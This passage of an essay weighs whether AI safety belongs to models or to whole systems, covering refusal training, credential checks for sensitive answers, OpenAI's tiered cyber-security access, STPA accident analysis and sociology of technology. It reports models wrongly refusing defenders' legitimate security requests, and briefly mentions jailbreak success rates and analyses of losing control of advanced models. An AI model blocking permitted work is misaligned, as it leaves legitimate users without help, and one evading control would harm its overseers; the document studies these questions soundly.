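Such judgements go out of date. KV.by's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* reports that GPT-6 Cyber, a security model OpenAI released in November 2026, produced working attacks for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier general-purpose model, managed 166 under comparable conditions. Both models are closed, so these figures don't measure what an open model adds, but nobody should rely on a verdict from early 2024 about what models can do to software. The choice of baseline also matters, because if developers compare each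 new model only with the one before it, every release may seem to add little while the total risk grows a great deal.

Narayanan and Kapoor also want to change what red teaming is for. They see no point in asking whether people can misuse a model, because the answer is always yes. They want testers to build the most powerful attacks that current models allow, to give defenders early warning. For example, testers might try to automate an entire intrusion, from scanning the victim's social media profiles to taking over an account, stealing data and hiding the traces.

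Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that developers would do a good job of checking how useful their own models are to attackers. A developer that finds its model giving a dangerous answer can train the answer away and avoid bad press. But a developer that finds its model useful for hacking in general can't fix that, and has to admit that it is knowingly releasing a tool for attackers, so it may prefer not to look. Narayanan and Kapoor would have outsiders do the checking, though they note that much of the early evidence on biological risk came from groups funded by a few organisations in the effective altruism movement.

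### Is the model sometimes the right place to intervene?

Cullen O'Keefe, who writes about AI and law, replied in May 2024 that safety is sometimes a model property, meaning that intervening on the model is sometimes a sensible way to improve safety. He thinks it takes skill to work out when that is the best option, and he objects to blanket statements that rule out intervening on either the model or its surroundings.

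This answers only part of what Narayanan and Kapoor claim. They say that nobody can settle most safety questions by looking at a model alone, and that could be true even if O'Keefe is right about where to intervene. Better brakes make a car safer, but whether it is safe at 100 kilometres an hour still depends on the road. Narayanan and Kapoor also call some work on models important, so they and O'Keefe disagree mainly about how much of the work belongs there. They say that defences against misuse should "almost always" be outside the model, while O'Keefe would decide case by case.

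He has a good case on that narrower question. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies to models that must decide whether to answer each request. A model trained without virology data doesn't face that decision, so its lack of context doesn't matter. But its developer has in effect chosen to refuse everyone, including the vaccine laboratory. By the arithmetic above, that is sensible when misuse would be catastrophic and legitimate users are few or can get help elsewhere, but it would be foolish to refuse everyone help with emails.

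Developers can also train a model to give part of an answer. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do this. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had learned to refuse when a request seemed malicious. It gave full instructions when asked in technical language how to remotely ignite a material used in fireworks, but refused when the same request was worded slightly more suspiciously.

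The new training bases the reward more on the answer than on the apparent intention behind the request. Each answer receives one score for safety and one for helpfulness, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product. A seriously unsafe answer scores 0 for safety and so gets no reward, however helpful it is. A vague but safe answer gets some reward, and more if it points the user to a legitimate source. GPT-5 declined to give the figures for the fireworks but offered to draw up a list of questions for the supplier.

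Yuan and colleagues tested this method on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, comparing two models that differed only in their safety training. The model trained with the new method gave safer answers when the user's intention was unclear. On openly malicious prompts the two models were about equally safe, but the new model's safe answers scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Another language model did much of the grading, and OpenAI was assessing its own method.

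The improvement supports O'Keefe, but it also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's premise, because the method works by relying less on guesses about intent. It therefore gives a licensed fireworks technician the same limited answer as everyone else. The method also works only when a harmful answer has a safer version, usually one with less detail. A phishing email has no safer version, because an email with harmless text is all the fraudster needs.

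*Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) takes a view close to O'Keefe's and recommends defence-in-depth, with controls on the training data, on the weights and around the finished model.

### Checking who is asking

If a model can't tell a vaccine researcher from an attacker, its developer could check instead. Wybitul proposes that developers give sensitive answers only to users whose identity or qualifications they have verified. In one of his examples, a vaccine researcher might ask which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise, but so might someone who wants a virus to escape the immune system and has split that project into innocent-looking questions. The model could ask why the user wants to know, but the user can make up an answer.

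Under the proposal, experts would sort sensitive knowledge into categories and decide which credentials each one requires. In Wybitul's illustration, anyone can ask about basic biology, a user who wants protocols for editing genes must prove their identity, and a user who asks about viral surface proteins needs a biosafety certificate. When the model starts to answer in a restricted category, the system would check the user's credentials and then answer, refuse or keep a closer record of the conversation. A person trying to assemble a weapon from harmless questions would need a genuine certificate, however they worded the questions.

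Offering verification is an improvement where a system already refuses, because users who decline to verify are no worse off. Where the system currently answers, requiring verification puts a new burden on honest users. To estimate this burden, Wybitul searched the topics of a million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for words related to pathogens, and found that even requiring verification for every match would affect only 0.85% of the conversations. That is a small share of the company's traffic, but the burden would fall mostly on biologists. The sample also included only conversations from Claude's free and ordinary paid accounts.

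Wybitul hasn't tested this proposal. He acknowledges that linking names to questions creates a risk of surveillance, and that researchers in countries without the right certificates could lose access. Some dangerous projects may also require only knowledge that honest work needs. And a certificate can show that someone is a virologist, but not what they intend to do.

### How OpenAI restricts Astra

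By 2026 developers were doing something similar for computer security, where defenders often need the same tools as criminals. A defender may write an *exploit*, a program that takes advantage of a flaw, to find out whether the flaw is serious. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described how OpenAI gave more capable tools to users who passed stricter checks, while Anthropic let only about 40 organisations use its Mythos Preview model. Wrongful refusals were already a problem. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that the leading models were refusing many defenders' requests.

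In August 2026 OpenAI divided its security programme, Daybreak, into two tiers. Blue is for most defenders, and Red is for people whose authorised work includes developing exploits. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) says that the filters around its models can block legitimate work, and that Blue removes them. It also reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as developing exploits or getting around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with the usual filters and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained further for security work, completed 95.0%.

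For these requests, verifying the user and removing the filters made almost no difference, because the refusals were in the model's weights. OpenAI had to train another model and use the identity checks to decide who could have it. Wybitul had considered giving different users separate models but thought it impractical because a company might need dozens, whereas OpenAI did it for one field. The test covers only the most sensitive requests, so it doesn't show how much Blue helps with everyday defence.

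GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was the first model OpenAI had placed at its "critical" level for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A model at that level may be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Fortune (2026) reported that the version OpenAI gave Daybreak customers at launch would help with common defensive tasks but not with developing exploits. OpenAI kept the most advanced features for certain partners.

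The rules had become more detailed by late November. According to an OpenAI help page, Astra refuses less often for users with Red access, and for Blue users inside an organisation approved for Red. Other Blue users get the same safeguards as the public. Even approved users must have Daybreak switched on for the request, and in OpenAI's coding app it is off by default. Individuals can't apply for Red. Two people who send Astra the same request may therefore get different answers because of where they work.

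Narayanan and Kapoor had expected developers to avoid discovering that their models were useful for hacking, because they could do nothing about it. OpenAI did look, announced the result and slowed the release. It responded to the discovery by restricting access, an option the 2024 essay had not considered. This works only while the weights stay closed, and only against outsiders. A dishonest employee of an approved company passes the same checks as an honest one. A thief might also take over an approved account, which is one reason to require stronger login security. OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to have hardware security keys since September.

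The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports complaints from security researchers that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use open models with the safeguards removed. If those models are good enough for the attackers' purposes, Astra's refusals prevent few attacks and mostly hinder defenders. If Astra is far better, the restrictions may be justified despite hindering defenders. The case for them depends on how much risk Astra adds beyond that of open models, which will change whenever someone publishes a stronger open model.

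### Models that see more

The 2024 essay describes a model that receives one request and no other context. Many systems now remember earlier conversations, open web pages and read whole codebases. A model that can follow the link in a draft email may find that it leads to a fake login page. Someone who wants an AI system to carry out a whole attack must also let it see the target, or at least much of the work. An attacker can still hide the purpose by splitting the job into small pieces, but must then do more of it without the system's help.

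The additional context a model receives can also be false. An attacker can forge a letter of permission or build a website that makes a target look like a test system. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company's newest security model learned to stay within the scope that researchers set. KV.by reports that in one of OpenAI's tests, the model left out-of-scope targets alone 99.93% of the time without extra instructions, and every time with them. Obeying a stated limit is valuable, but it doesn't establish that the user had the right to set it. OpenAI's rules make users responsible for testing only systems they own or have permission to test.

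Developers could also give a model verified facts about the user. Wybitul thinks this is possible in theory, although he expects it to be harder to inspect and adjust than a separate check. A model with such facts could judge many requests better than Narayanan and Kapoor suggested, so their claim that models lack context is now too general. But the facts would come from identity checks, employers and account records, which supports their view that much of the defence must be outside the model. Even with verified facts, the model would have very little to judge if a fraudster asked only for a polite email about Friday's deadline.

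## The argument that safety belongs to the whole system

Narayanan and Kapoor's fraudster uses a working model for a bad purpose. Safety engineers study accidents, where nobody intends harm, and some of these happen while the equipment is working properly. On 1 July 2002 two aircraft were heading for a collision over Überlingen, in southern Germany. Each carried a device that detects nearby traffic and tells the pilots to climb or descend. The devices told one crew to climb and the other to descend, which would have kept the aircraft apart. But an air traffic controller had just told the first crew to descend, and they obeyed him. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

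Both devices did what their designers intended, but the rules did not make it clear enough whether a crew should follow the device or the controller. Nobody could have found this gap by testing the devices. Kroll and colleagues argue that such gaps leave it unclear who is responsible for avoiding the harm.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, holds that safety is an emergent property. Kroll and colleagues explain that such a property is simple to describe for the whole system but awkward or impossible to describe for its parts. For example, we can describe the danger over Überlingen simply, as one crew receiving contradictory instructions, but only if we consider the device, the controller and the crew together.

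In the early 2000s Leveson proposed a model of accidents called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Older methods explain an accident as a chain of broken parts and human errors. Leveson explains it as a failure of control, in which a person, machine or organisation should have kept some process within safe limits and didn't.

### Reliable parts and unsafe systems

A part is reliable if it consistently meets its specification. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies Leveson's lessons to AI, beginning with her claim that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety.

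One of Dobbe's examples shows that a system can be unsafe without malfunctioning. In May 2016 Joshua Brown died in Florida when his Tesla, driving in its "Autopilot" mode, hit a lorry crossing the road. American investigators found that Tesla had not designed the system to recognise a lorry crossing its path, so missing one was not a malfunction. They also found that the design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. Dobbe suggests that Tesla should either have enabled the system to detect crossing lorries or have restricted it to situations where missing one couldn't cause a crash.

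Kroll and colleagues describe an American model that helped decide which patients should receive extra care. It used the cost of a patient's treatment as a measure of how ill the patient was. Treatment for Black patients had cost less than treatment for white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated Black patients' needs. Predicting costs more accurately would not have fixed this. The "AUC" in the paper's title is a common score for how well a model tells two classes apart, and Kroll and colleagues argue that a system that causes harm is unsafe however high its model scores.

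High reliability isn't always necessary for safety. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, points out that airlines can use AI weather forecasts that are sometimes wrong, because crews receive live measurements and train for sudden changes in the weather. The crew has other information and usually some time to react. A patient with an automatic insulin pump may have neither, and then much of the patient's safety depends on the pump's reliability. Dobbe himself says that reliability was a good guide to safety when most accidents came from broken parts.

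### Three parts in new settings

Some of the best evidence for Leveson's view comes from parts that worked acceptably in one system and then caused a disaster in another. Leveson and Clark Turner investigated one such case, the Therac-25, a machine that treated cancer with radiation. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and several died. The machine could aim a weak beam of electrons at the patient, or fire a far stronger beam at a metal target to produce X-rays. On two occasions at a hospital in Texas, an operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry within seconds. Each time, the software missed part of the correction, and the machine fired the strong beam with no target in the way.

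An earlier machine, the Therac-20, had the same software flaw, but it also had protective circuits that worked independently of the software, so the flaw only blew fuses. The manufacturer left those circuits out of the Therac-25. The software was defective all along, but the Therac-20's good record was evidence about the software and circuits together, and little evidence of what the software would do without them. According to Kroll and colleagues, overconfidence in the design also led operators and regulators to discount the early incidents.

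The Ariane 5 rocket failed on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, because of navigation software that had worked well on Ariane 4. The software stored a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed in a space that could hold nothing above 32,767. Engineers had concluded that Ariane 4 would never reach this limit, so they left that calculation unprotected. Ariane 5 used the same code, although it had no use for the calculation after lift-off. It followed a different flight path and gained horizontal speed much faster, so the number passed the limit. The navigation unit then shut itself down, as its specification required, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds into the flight.

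The rocket had a backup unit, but it ran the same software and had shut down for the same reason a moment earlier. Engineers call this a *common mode failure*. Suppose each of two units fails on one flight in a thousand. Both will fail on only one flight in a million if their failures are independent, but on one in a thousand if the same conditions make both fail. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) raise a similar concern about using one AI model to guard another, since two models trained on the same data will probably have similar limitations.

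In the third case, the part itself had also changed. Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had a flight-control function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. The KC-46, a military tanker, already used a version of MCAS that compared two sensors. The airliner's version relied on one, and could push the nose down repeatedly if that sensor was wrong. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings triggered MCAS on two flights, and both crashed, killing 346 people.

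Kroll and colleagues say that business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities for the new function, MCAS. The company argued to regulators that the function's success in the tanker was sufficient evidence, and pilots didn't learn of key differences. MCAS had kept its name and basic purpose, but the aircraft, the sensors and what the pilots knew had changed, so the tanker's record was weak evidence about the function and even weaker evidence about the airliner. A clinic whose supplier updates a model without changing the product's name could easily make the same mistake.

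### From losses to unsafe actions

Leveson and John Thomas developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding such dangers before an accident. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) tried it on three AI systems, one of which warns doctors that a premature baby may be developing sepsis.

Suppose a clinic installs an assistant built on a language model. It reads the symptoms that patients type in on arrival and suggests "emergency", "today" or "routine". A nurse confirms or changes the suggestion, and booking software puts the patient in the matching queue.

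The analysts begin by listing the *losses* they want to prevent. For the clinic, these might be avoidable injury or death, the exposure of private medical details, and wasted time that other patients need. Losses don't have to be physical. Rismani and colleagues included loss of creativity for software that helps artists make storyboards.

Next, the analysts identify *hazards*. Leveson uses this word more narrowly than Zanotti and colleagues do, to mean a state of the system that leads to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. Leaving a patient with an urgent condition unchecked in the routine queue is a hazard in this sense, but a heart attack isn't, because the clinic can't prevent it. This definition focuses the analysts on what the clinic can control, and they can turn each hazard into a rule, such as "no patient with an urgent condition may wait unchecked".

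The analysts then draw a diagram of who or what controls what. The manager sets staffing levels and targets, the nurse controls the queues, and the assistant advises the nurse. Instructions run down the diagram and information runs back up. Each controller acts on some picture of the situation, and Leveson attributes many accidents to inaccurate pictures. The assistant's place in the diagram depends on the clinic's rules. Rismani and colleagues point out that if a hospital requires doctors to use a warning system, the system in effect becomes a controller, even though it officially only supports their decisions. The clinic's assistant could acquire similar power if nurses had to justify every disagreement with it in writing.

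In the third step, the analysts look for *unsafe control actions*. For each decision in the diagram, they consider what would happen if someone failed to make it, made it wrongly or at the wrong time, or kept it in effect for too long or not long enough (*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, 2025). The table shows this analysis for the nurse.

| What could go wrong | Example in the invented clinic |
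|---|---|
| The nurse doesn't act | A patient with chest pain stays in the routine queue |
| The nurse acts wrongly | Patients with minor complaints fill the emergency queue, and urgent ones wait behind them |
| The nurse acts too late | A patient moves to the emergency queue after three hours |
| The nurse stops too soon | Nobody rechecks patients once they have a rating |

Finally, the analysts work out why anyone would act in these ways. For example, a man might type at nine o'clock that he is tired and has a cold. The assistant suggests "routine", as most doctors would, and the nurse agrees. At ten he develops chest pain and tells the receptionist, who isn't allowed to edit medical records and asks him to wait for the nurse. The nurse believes that the assistant keeps reassessing patients, but it reads each form only once, as its supplier specified. At noon the man is still in the routine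 queue, even though the assistant met its specification and the staff followed their instructions.

A more accurate assistant would not have helped him, but a button that let the receptionist call the nurse might have. The analysts would then repeat the process with the button included, because the nurse might start to ignore it if it sounded every few minutes. The sociologist Charles Perrow thought extra safeguards could make complex systems more dangerous by adding to their complexity. According to Kroll and colleagues, Leveson answers that a safeguard can help if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the system and check it against that model. Redesigning the system to remove the hazard is better still.

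Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026), in *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, carried out a full STPA of doctors working with diagnostic software. They identified four losses and five hazards, then derived twelve unsafe control actions and 22 scenarios that could lead to them. The hazards included doctors relying too heavily on the software and doctors disregarding it. A warning meant to reduce the first could make the second worse, so designers can't deal with each hazard separately. The team built a prototype screen based on the analysis but hasn't yet tested it with doctors. The study shows that STPA can produce a detailed list of dangers, but not that using it prevents harm.

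Kroll and colleagues also caution that such an analysis covers only what the analysts put inside its boundaries, and that the more detailed it is, the more likely people are to treat passing it as proof of safety. STPA has not displaced older methods, even in radiation therapy, the Therac-25's field. Six of the studies in *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* used STPA, and eleven used fault trees, which trace a failure back through the combinations of events that could cause it.

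### Three layers of evaluation

Most tests of AI cover much less than an STPA does. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) draws on Leveson's work to propose evaluations at three layers. At the *capability* layer, testers examine the AI system and its technical parts, for example by measuring how often it makes false statements. At the *human interaction* layer, they study what happens when people use the system, such as whether they believe those statements. At the *systemic impact* layer, they look for effects on society, such as a loss of trust in the news.

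Testers at the clinic could measure how often the assistant rates written cases correctly, then whether nurses notice its mistakes, and whether patients who write poorly wait longer across the district. Good results at one layer wouldn't guarantee good results at the next. Dobbe (2022) gives an example from policing. Developers can reduce bias in software that predicts crime, but if officers already patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, they will make more arrests there. Those arrests may become training data for the next version.

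Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind also collected the safety evaluations of generative AI they knew of up to October 2023. Most tested the capability layer, and few dealt with human interaction or systemic impact. The survey is three years old, so the balance may have changed. The researchers consider capability tests essential, partly because they can give early warning of harm.

Testing at all three layers could still miss the problem in the case of the man with chest pain. The assistant would do well on written cases, and nurses might do well in a trial without a receptionist. Weidinger and colleagues recognise that the layers affect one another, but to find this problem, someone would have to trace how information moves between particular people and machines, as in STPA.

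Kroll and colleagues don't think it's enough to put safeguards outside the model either, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. They regard a filter as one more component, and criticise companies that leave safety to filters or a "human in the loop". People who supervise automation without actively controlling it tend to become complacent and lose track of what is happening. When one of Uber's automated cars killed a cyclist in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, although the automated system had also failed to recognise the cyclist. The clinic's nurse could be in the same position.

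In his 2025 paper, Dobbe argues that the *International AI Safety Report* confuses safety with reliability. The report defined the safety of an AI system mainly as avoiding harmful outputs, and it counted interfaces and filters as part of the system but not the people who use it. Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, and that simpler models may be the more logical choice where lives are at stake.

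This conclusion needs more than the claim that safety belongs to systems, since that claim implies that a model in isolation is neither safe nor unsafe. Dobbe adds a claim about the models themselves, that general-purpose models are too complex for anyone to understand well enough to predict what they will do in a demanding setting. This is a good reason to keep them out of insulin pumps, but a much weaker reason to stop a marketing firm from using one to draft advertisements.

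### Hazards not tied to one use

McDermid and colleagues, at the University of York, use *upstream* safety to mean work on the general capabilities of AI models, and *downstream* safety to mean the assessment of a product in its setting. A humanoid robot in a care home must limit the force it uses on frail people, while the same robot in a factory may mainly need a dependable way for maintenance staff to switch off its autonomy before they approach. Analysing a part without knowing how it will be used is possible, but McDermid and colleagues have found it difficult. One of them advised on an electric motor that a carmaker could fit to each wheel, to an axle, or in some combination. Covering every possible arrangement was more complicated than analysing one actual design.

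Downstream engineers use the term *particular risks* for cases where the failure of one part can have far-reaching effects. The standard example is a jet engine that bursts and throws out fragments, which can cut power, hydraulic and fuel lines. McDermid and colleagues suggest that the dangerous capabilities in Google DeepMind's safety framework, such as helping non-experts to develop biological threats, are perhaps best thought of as particular risks. These capabilities don't belong to any one application, so they aren't hazards in the downstream sense.

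Aviation also shows how engineers can divide the work on such a risk, doing some of it on the engine alone and relying on the aircraft and crew for the rest. The maker of a jet engine must demonstrate on a test stand that the casing will contain a broken fan blade. But a casing strong enough to contain a burst turbine disc would be too heavy to fly, so aircraft designers also have to keep vital lines apart. In 2010 a disc burst on a Qantas A380 and damaged many systems, but the crew landed safely and nobody was hurt.

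In their filtering experiments, O'Brien and colleagues removed a possible source of danger from the model. Leveson also prefers to remove hazards, so her view allows engineers to change the model itself. But it requires them to check what the change achieves in the whole system, where, for example, a search engine may supply the knowledge the model lacks.

McDermid and colleagues still maintain that nobody can judge the benefit or risk of a capability apart from its use. A model that can acquire computing power for itself might use it to make pictures of cats or to search for signs of cancer. They also note that in some tests, tens of per cent of jailbreak attempts succeed, whereas downstream engineers may aim for no more than one unsafe failure in a million hours. How much this gap matters depends on what a successful jailbreak makes possible in a given product. But if a model could help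 a novice make a weapon, its developer would have to consider so many possible uses that it would be sensible to start with the capability itself.

### Is AI itself a source of disaster?

Kroll and colleagues think it is a mistake to treat AI as a catastrophe in its own right or to speculate about technology that nobody has built, particularly if this distracts people from systems that already exist. They want AI safety to focus on current harms, many of them to people who are already marginalised.

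The control diagrams its proponents favour give this position some support. Nobody can draw one for "superintelligence" without deciding where the system runs, what it has access to and who supervises it. A prediction of disaster that leaves out these details gives engineers little to work with, but that is a reason to make the prediction more specific rather than ignore it.

Safety engineers routinely consider accidents that have never happened. Kroll and colleagues recommend involving people who focus on worst cases and holding premortems, in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works out why. An AI company could hold a premortem about losing control of a model. Rismani and colleagues found that standard STPA needs an addition to cover AI systems whose capabilities outgrow their safeguards through retraining, updates or wider use.

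Other researchers have applied Leveson's methods to loss of control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) emphasises that each AI in a system might operate exactly as trained and still cause hazards. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies several safety-engineering methods to AI companies' internal use of their most advanced models, and identifies dangerous scenarios that it says current risk frameworks don't address. Both papers show that a systems approach can be used to analyse loss of control, though neither shows that a disaster is likely.

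Kroll and colleagues are more convincing about what has to happen after someone identifies a danger. In 1986, a few engineers warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather, but Diane Vaughan's study found that NASA had come to treat warning signs as normal. An analyst at an AI company may find a way the company could lose control of a model, but the finding will protect people only if someone with the authority to stop the work is willing to listen.

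## The argument that people make a technology safe or unsafe by using it

Some sociologists of technology think people produce a technology's effects by using it repeatedly, so the same machine could be safe in one workplace and dangerous in another that looks identical on paper. In a clinic, they are more interested in what nurses end up doing with an AI assistant's suggestions, week after week, than in what an analyst's control diagram shows the nurses are supposed to do.

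### Identical scanners in two hospitals

In the early 1980s, two Massachusetts hospitals bought the same model of CT scanner, a machine that combines X-rays from many angles into images of slices through the body. Stephen Barley, who studies work and organisations, watched the staff learn to use it. In *Technology as an Occasion for Structuring* (1986), he called the hospitals Urban and Suburban. According to the management podcast Talking About Organizations, he recorded episodes of cooperation, conflict and reconciliation between established radiologists, the doctors who interpret the images, and young technologists, who run the machines.

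The two departments had identical scanners, but their staff differed in experience. At Suburban, technologists with experience of CT worked with radiologists who mostly had none. The technologists often had to explain things to the radiologists, and did so indirectly to avoid seeming to teach them. The radiologists found this embarrassing and began to stay away from the scanner, leaving the technologists to make many of the routine decisions. At Urban, radiologists who knew the scanner gave orders to technologists who didn't, sometimes reversed those orders, and criticised mistakes. The technologists there learned to ask before acting. Both departments became less centralised over time, but the change was much greater at Suburban.

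Orlikowski (1992) explains in *The Duality of Technology* that Barley treated the scanner as a trigger of change rather than its cause. The scanner upset the old division of labour in both departments, and what replaced it depended on each department's history. Barley's study is the best known of several with this pattern. Hunter (2010) notes in *Same technology, different outcome?* that other researchers have also found very different consequences when highly similar organisations adopted the same technology.

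Barley studied only two hospitals, so he could not separate the effect of expertise from their other differences. He also studied who made the decisions, not how many patients were harmed. It isn't obvious which department was safer, because a technologist used to waiting for orders may be slow to stop a scan that looks wrong, while one who works alone may have nobody to catch her mistakes. The study does show that a buyer could not have learned from the scanner's specification who would be in a position to catch mistakes.

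Orlikowski, who studies organisations at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, points out that Barley allowed the CT scanner's meaning to vary between hospitals but treated its physical form and function as fixed. She accepts this for scanners, which have fairly standard functions, but not for information technology, which different users can turn into quite different tools. Her objection applies even more strongly to language models, since a user can change what a model does by typing a sentence.

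### One program, several technologies

Orlikowski's later paper *Technologies-in-Practice* (1999) separates two things that people usually call by the same name. The *artefact* is the machine or program itself, which has material properties regardless of who uses it. The *technology-in-practice* is the pattern of use that people produce by working with the artefact repeatedly. Orlikowski borrows a comparison from the anthropologist Jean Lave, who studied how people do arithmetic in supermarkets. The building is the same for everyone, but a shopper who never goes down certain aisles has, in effect, a different supermarket from one who does.

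Orlikowski gives the example of software that helps Americans fill in their tax returns. The developers build in their knowledge of tax law, and users can't invent a new form or calculate the totals in their own way. For most of the year the software sits unused. In April some people use it as intended, but others might print blank forms and complete them by hand, or use it to learn about the tax code. The software limits what people can do with it but doesn't determine which of these things they do.

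Orlikowski makes the stronger claim that rules and resources exist only in use, an idea she takes from the sociologist Anthony Giddens. A field exists whether or not anyone farms it, but in his account it becomes a resource only when people make it part of some activity. She treats rules the same way, so a voting procedure in meeting software is only a feature of the program until a group votes with it. Designers can therefore build features into a technology, but not the rules that people will follow. Those rules come from practice and shape later practice, because people draw on their habits and memories each time they act. The published version of the paper, *Using Technology and Constituting Structures*, calls this way of studying technology a "practice lens".

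The claim matters for safeguards. Suppose the clinic's software requires a nurse to click "confirm" before a patient joins a queue. If the nurses read each case first, the clinic has a rule that a person checks every rating. It has no such rule if they have got used to clicking without looking, but an inspector who examined only the software would find the same safeguard in both cases.

Orlikowski's main evidence comes from Notes, a program Lotus Development Corporation released in 1989. It offered email, shared databases for discussion, and tools for building applications. A large consulting firm, which she calls Alpha, bought thousands of copies because its consultants kept solving problems that colleagues in other offices had already solved. Alpha's chief information officer hoped the consultants would use Notes to share what they knew.

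Most of the consultants Orlikowski studied hardly used Notes. She followed half a dozen managers and partners for a few days after their training, and they spent an average of two minutes a day on it, usually to check for email. Some doubted it was useful for their work. Others didn't want to spend time on something they couldn't bill to a client. Many thought sharing expertise would hurt their chances in a firm that promoted people for knowing what others didn't and dismissed those it didn't promote. A smaller group used Notes, but mainly to do old tasks faster, such as sending memos.

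Alpha's own technical staff, about 40 people, used the same program to exchange solutions and help one another. They didn't have to bill their hours or compete for promotion in the same way. At a software company that Orlikowski calls Zeta, the 50 specialists who answered customers' technical questions used the program to record each call in a database, which grew from about 4,000 entries in December 1992 to 35,000 two years later. By then they reported solving up to half of their problems just by searching it. They also began to browse one another's unsolved cases and offer help without being asked.

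The comparison between Alpha and Zeta is imperfect because Zeta had built its own application for tracking calls inside Notes, so the two groups were not using quite the same software. Zeta's managers also rewarded people for documenting their work. The comparison within Alpha is better evidence because the consultants and the technical staff had the same product and the same employer, though they differed in technical skill as well as in incentives. As with the scanners, none of this measured safety, but it could bear on it. For example, if a hospital introduced a shared database of AI errors, doctors who feared blame might leave it as empty as Alpha's consultants left theirs.

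### The dispute over guns

Orlikowski keeps the artefact in her account, though somewhat uneasily. She quotes the British sociologists Keith Grint and Steve Woolgar, who write that technology is never available "in a raw, untainted state", and describes her own distinction as an analytical tool, not a claim about what exists. Grint and Woolgar go further and reject the idea that a machine has effects of its own apart from how people interpret it. They compare a technology to a text, with developers as writers and users as readers, according to *Ghouls in the machine*, a review of their book in Times Higher Education.

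Guns are an obvious difficulty for this view. Rob Kling, an American scholar of computing and society, pointed out that it is much harder to kill a platoon of soldiers with a dozen roses than with well-aimed bullets. Grint and Woolgar answered him in *Computers, Guns, and Roses* (1992). They argued that even a gun's lethality can't be known apart from social interpretation, because people learn what a gun did only through someone's account of it. A doctor has to pronounce the victim dead, a coroner has to decide that the bullet was the cause, and a court may have to decide whether to blame the shooter, the manufacturer or the army. Kling replied in *When Gunfire Shatters Bone*, accusing them of reducing systems that are partly technical to nothing but social relationships.

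Brey's *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology* explains the reasoning behind "strong" social constructivism, his term for views like Grint and Woolgar's. Its supporters hold that sociologists have no independent access to the world, and so cannot use it to check what other people say about a machine. They conclude that sociologists should explain beliefs by social causes, whether the beliefs seem true or false, and never say that people came to trust a machine because it worked. "Mild" constructivists also study how society shapes technology, but they are willing to say that technologies have properties and effects, usually in a particular social setting.

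The strong version is useful as a method, because a historian who assumes that the better design won may never notice that the losing side had less money. But leaving a gun's lethality out of an explanation doesn't show that the gun isn't lethal. And if knowing about guns only through descriptions were a reason to deny that they have powers of their own, it would be an equally good reason to deny that societies do, since we know about social groups and their negotiations only through descriptions too.

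People who have never seen a gun might mistake a loaded one for a hammer. If it goes off, it can shatter a bone. Kling is right that their interpretation doesn't explain the fracture, though it helps explain why one of them was holding the gun by the barrel. Grint and Woolgar are right about much of the social context, including who carries guns, who gets blamed for a death, and how much danger a society accepts. Since safety means freedom from *unacceptable* risk, these social judgements are part of any argument about whether guns are safe, but they can't make a loaded gun harmless.

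Interpretation matters more for chatbots than for guns, because text usually does harm through its reader. A philosophy student might find a gloomy remark about death commonplace, while a despairing boy might take the same remark as a reason to end his life. The boy's interpretation would then be part of what causes the harm. But some text that language models write can do harm without a reader. For example, a program written to break into a hospital's computers will work no matter what anyone at the hospital thinks it is.

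### What an object makes possible

The psychologist James Gibson coined the noun *affordance* for what an environment makes it possible for an animal to do. An affordance, he wrote, "points both ways, to the environment and to the observer". A person can grasp an object only if it has opposite surfaces closer together than the span of the hand, so a ball that an adult can grasp may be too big for a child. Whether a particular person can grasp a particular ball is still a matter of fact, not opinion.

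Hutchby (2001), in *Technologies, Texts and Affordances*, used the idea of affordances to find a middle way between Grint and Woolgar and those who think technology determines how people live. He argued that an artefact's material both enables and constrains people, which limits how they can interpret it. He tested this on a case from Grint and Woolgar's own research, in which a computer company asked a woman, Ruth, to connect a printer to its new machine while its staff watched. She read the manual, examined the computer, failed and asked for help. The staff investigated and announced that the task was impossible because they had given her a cable for an earlier model.

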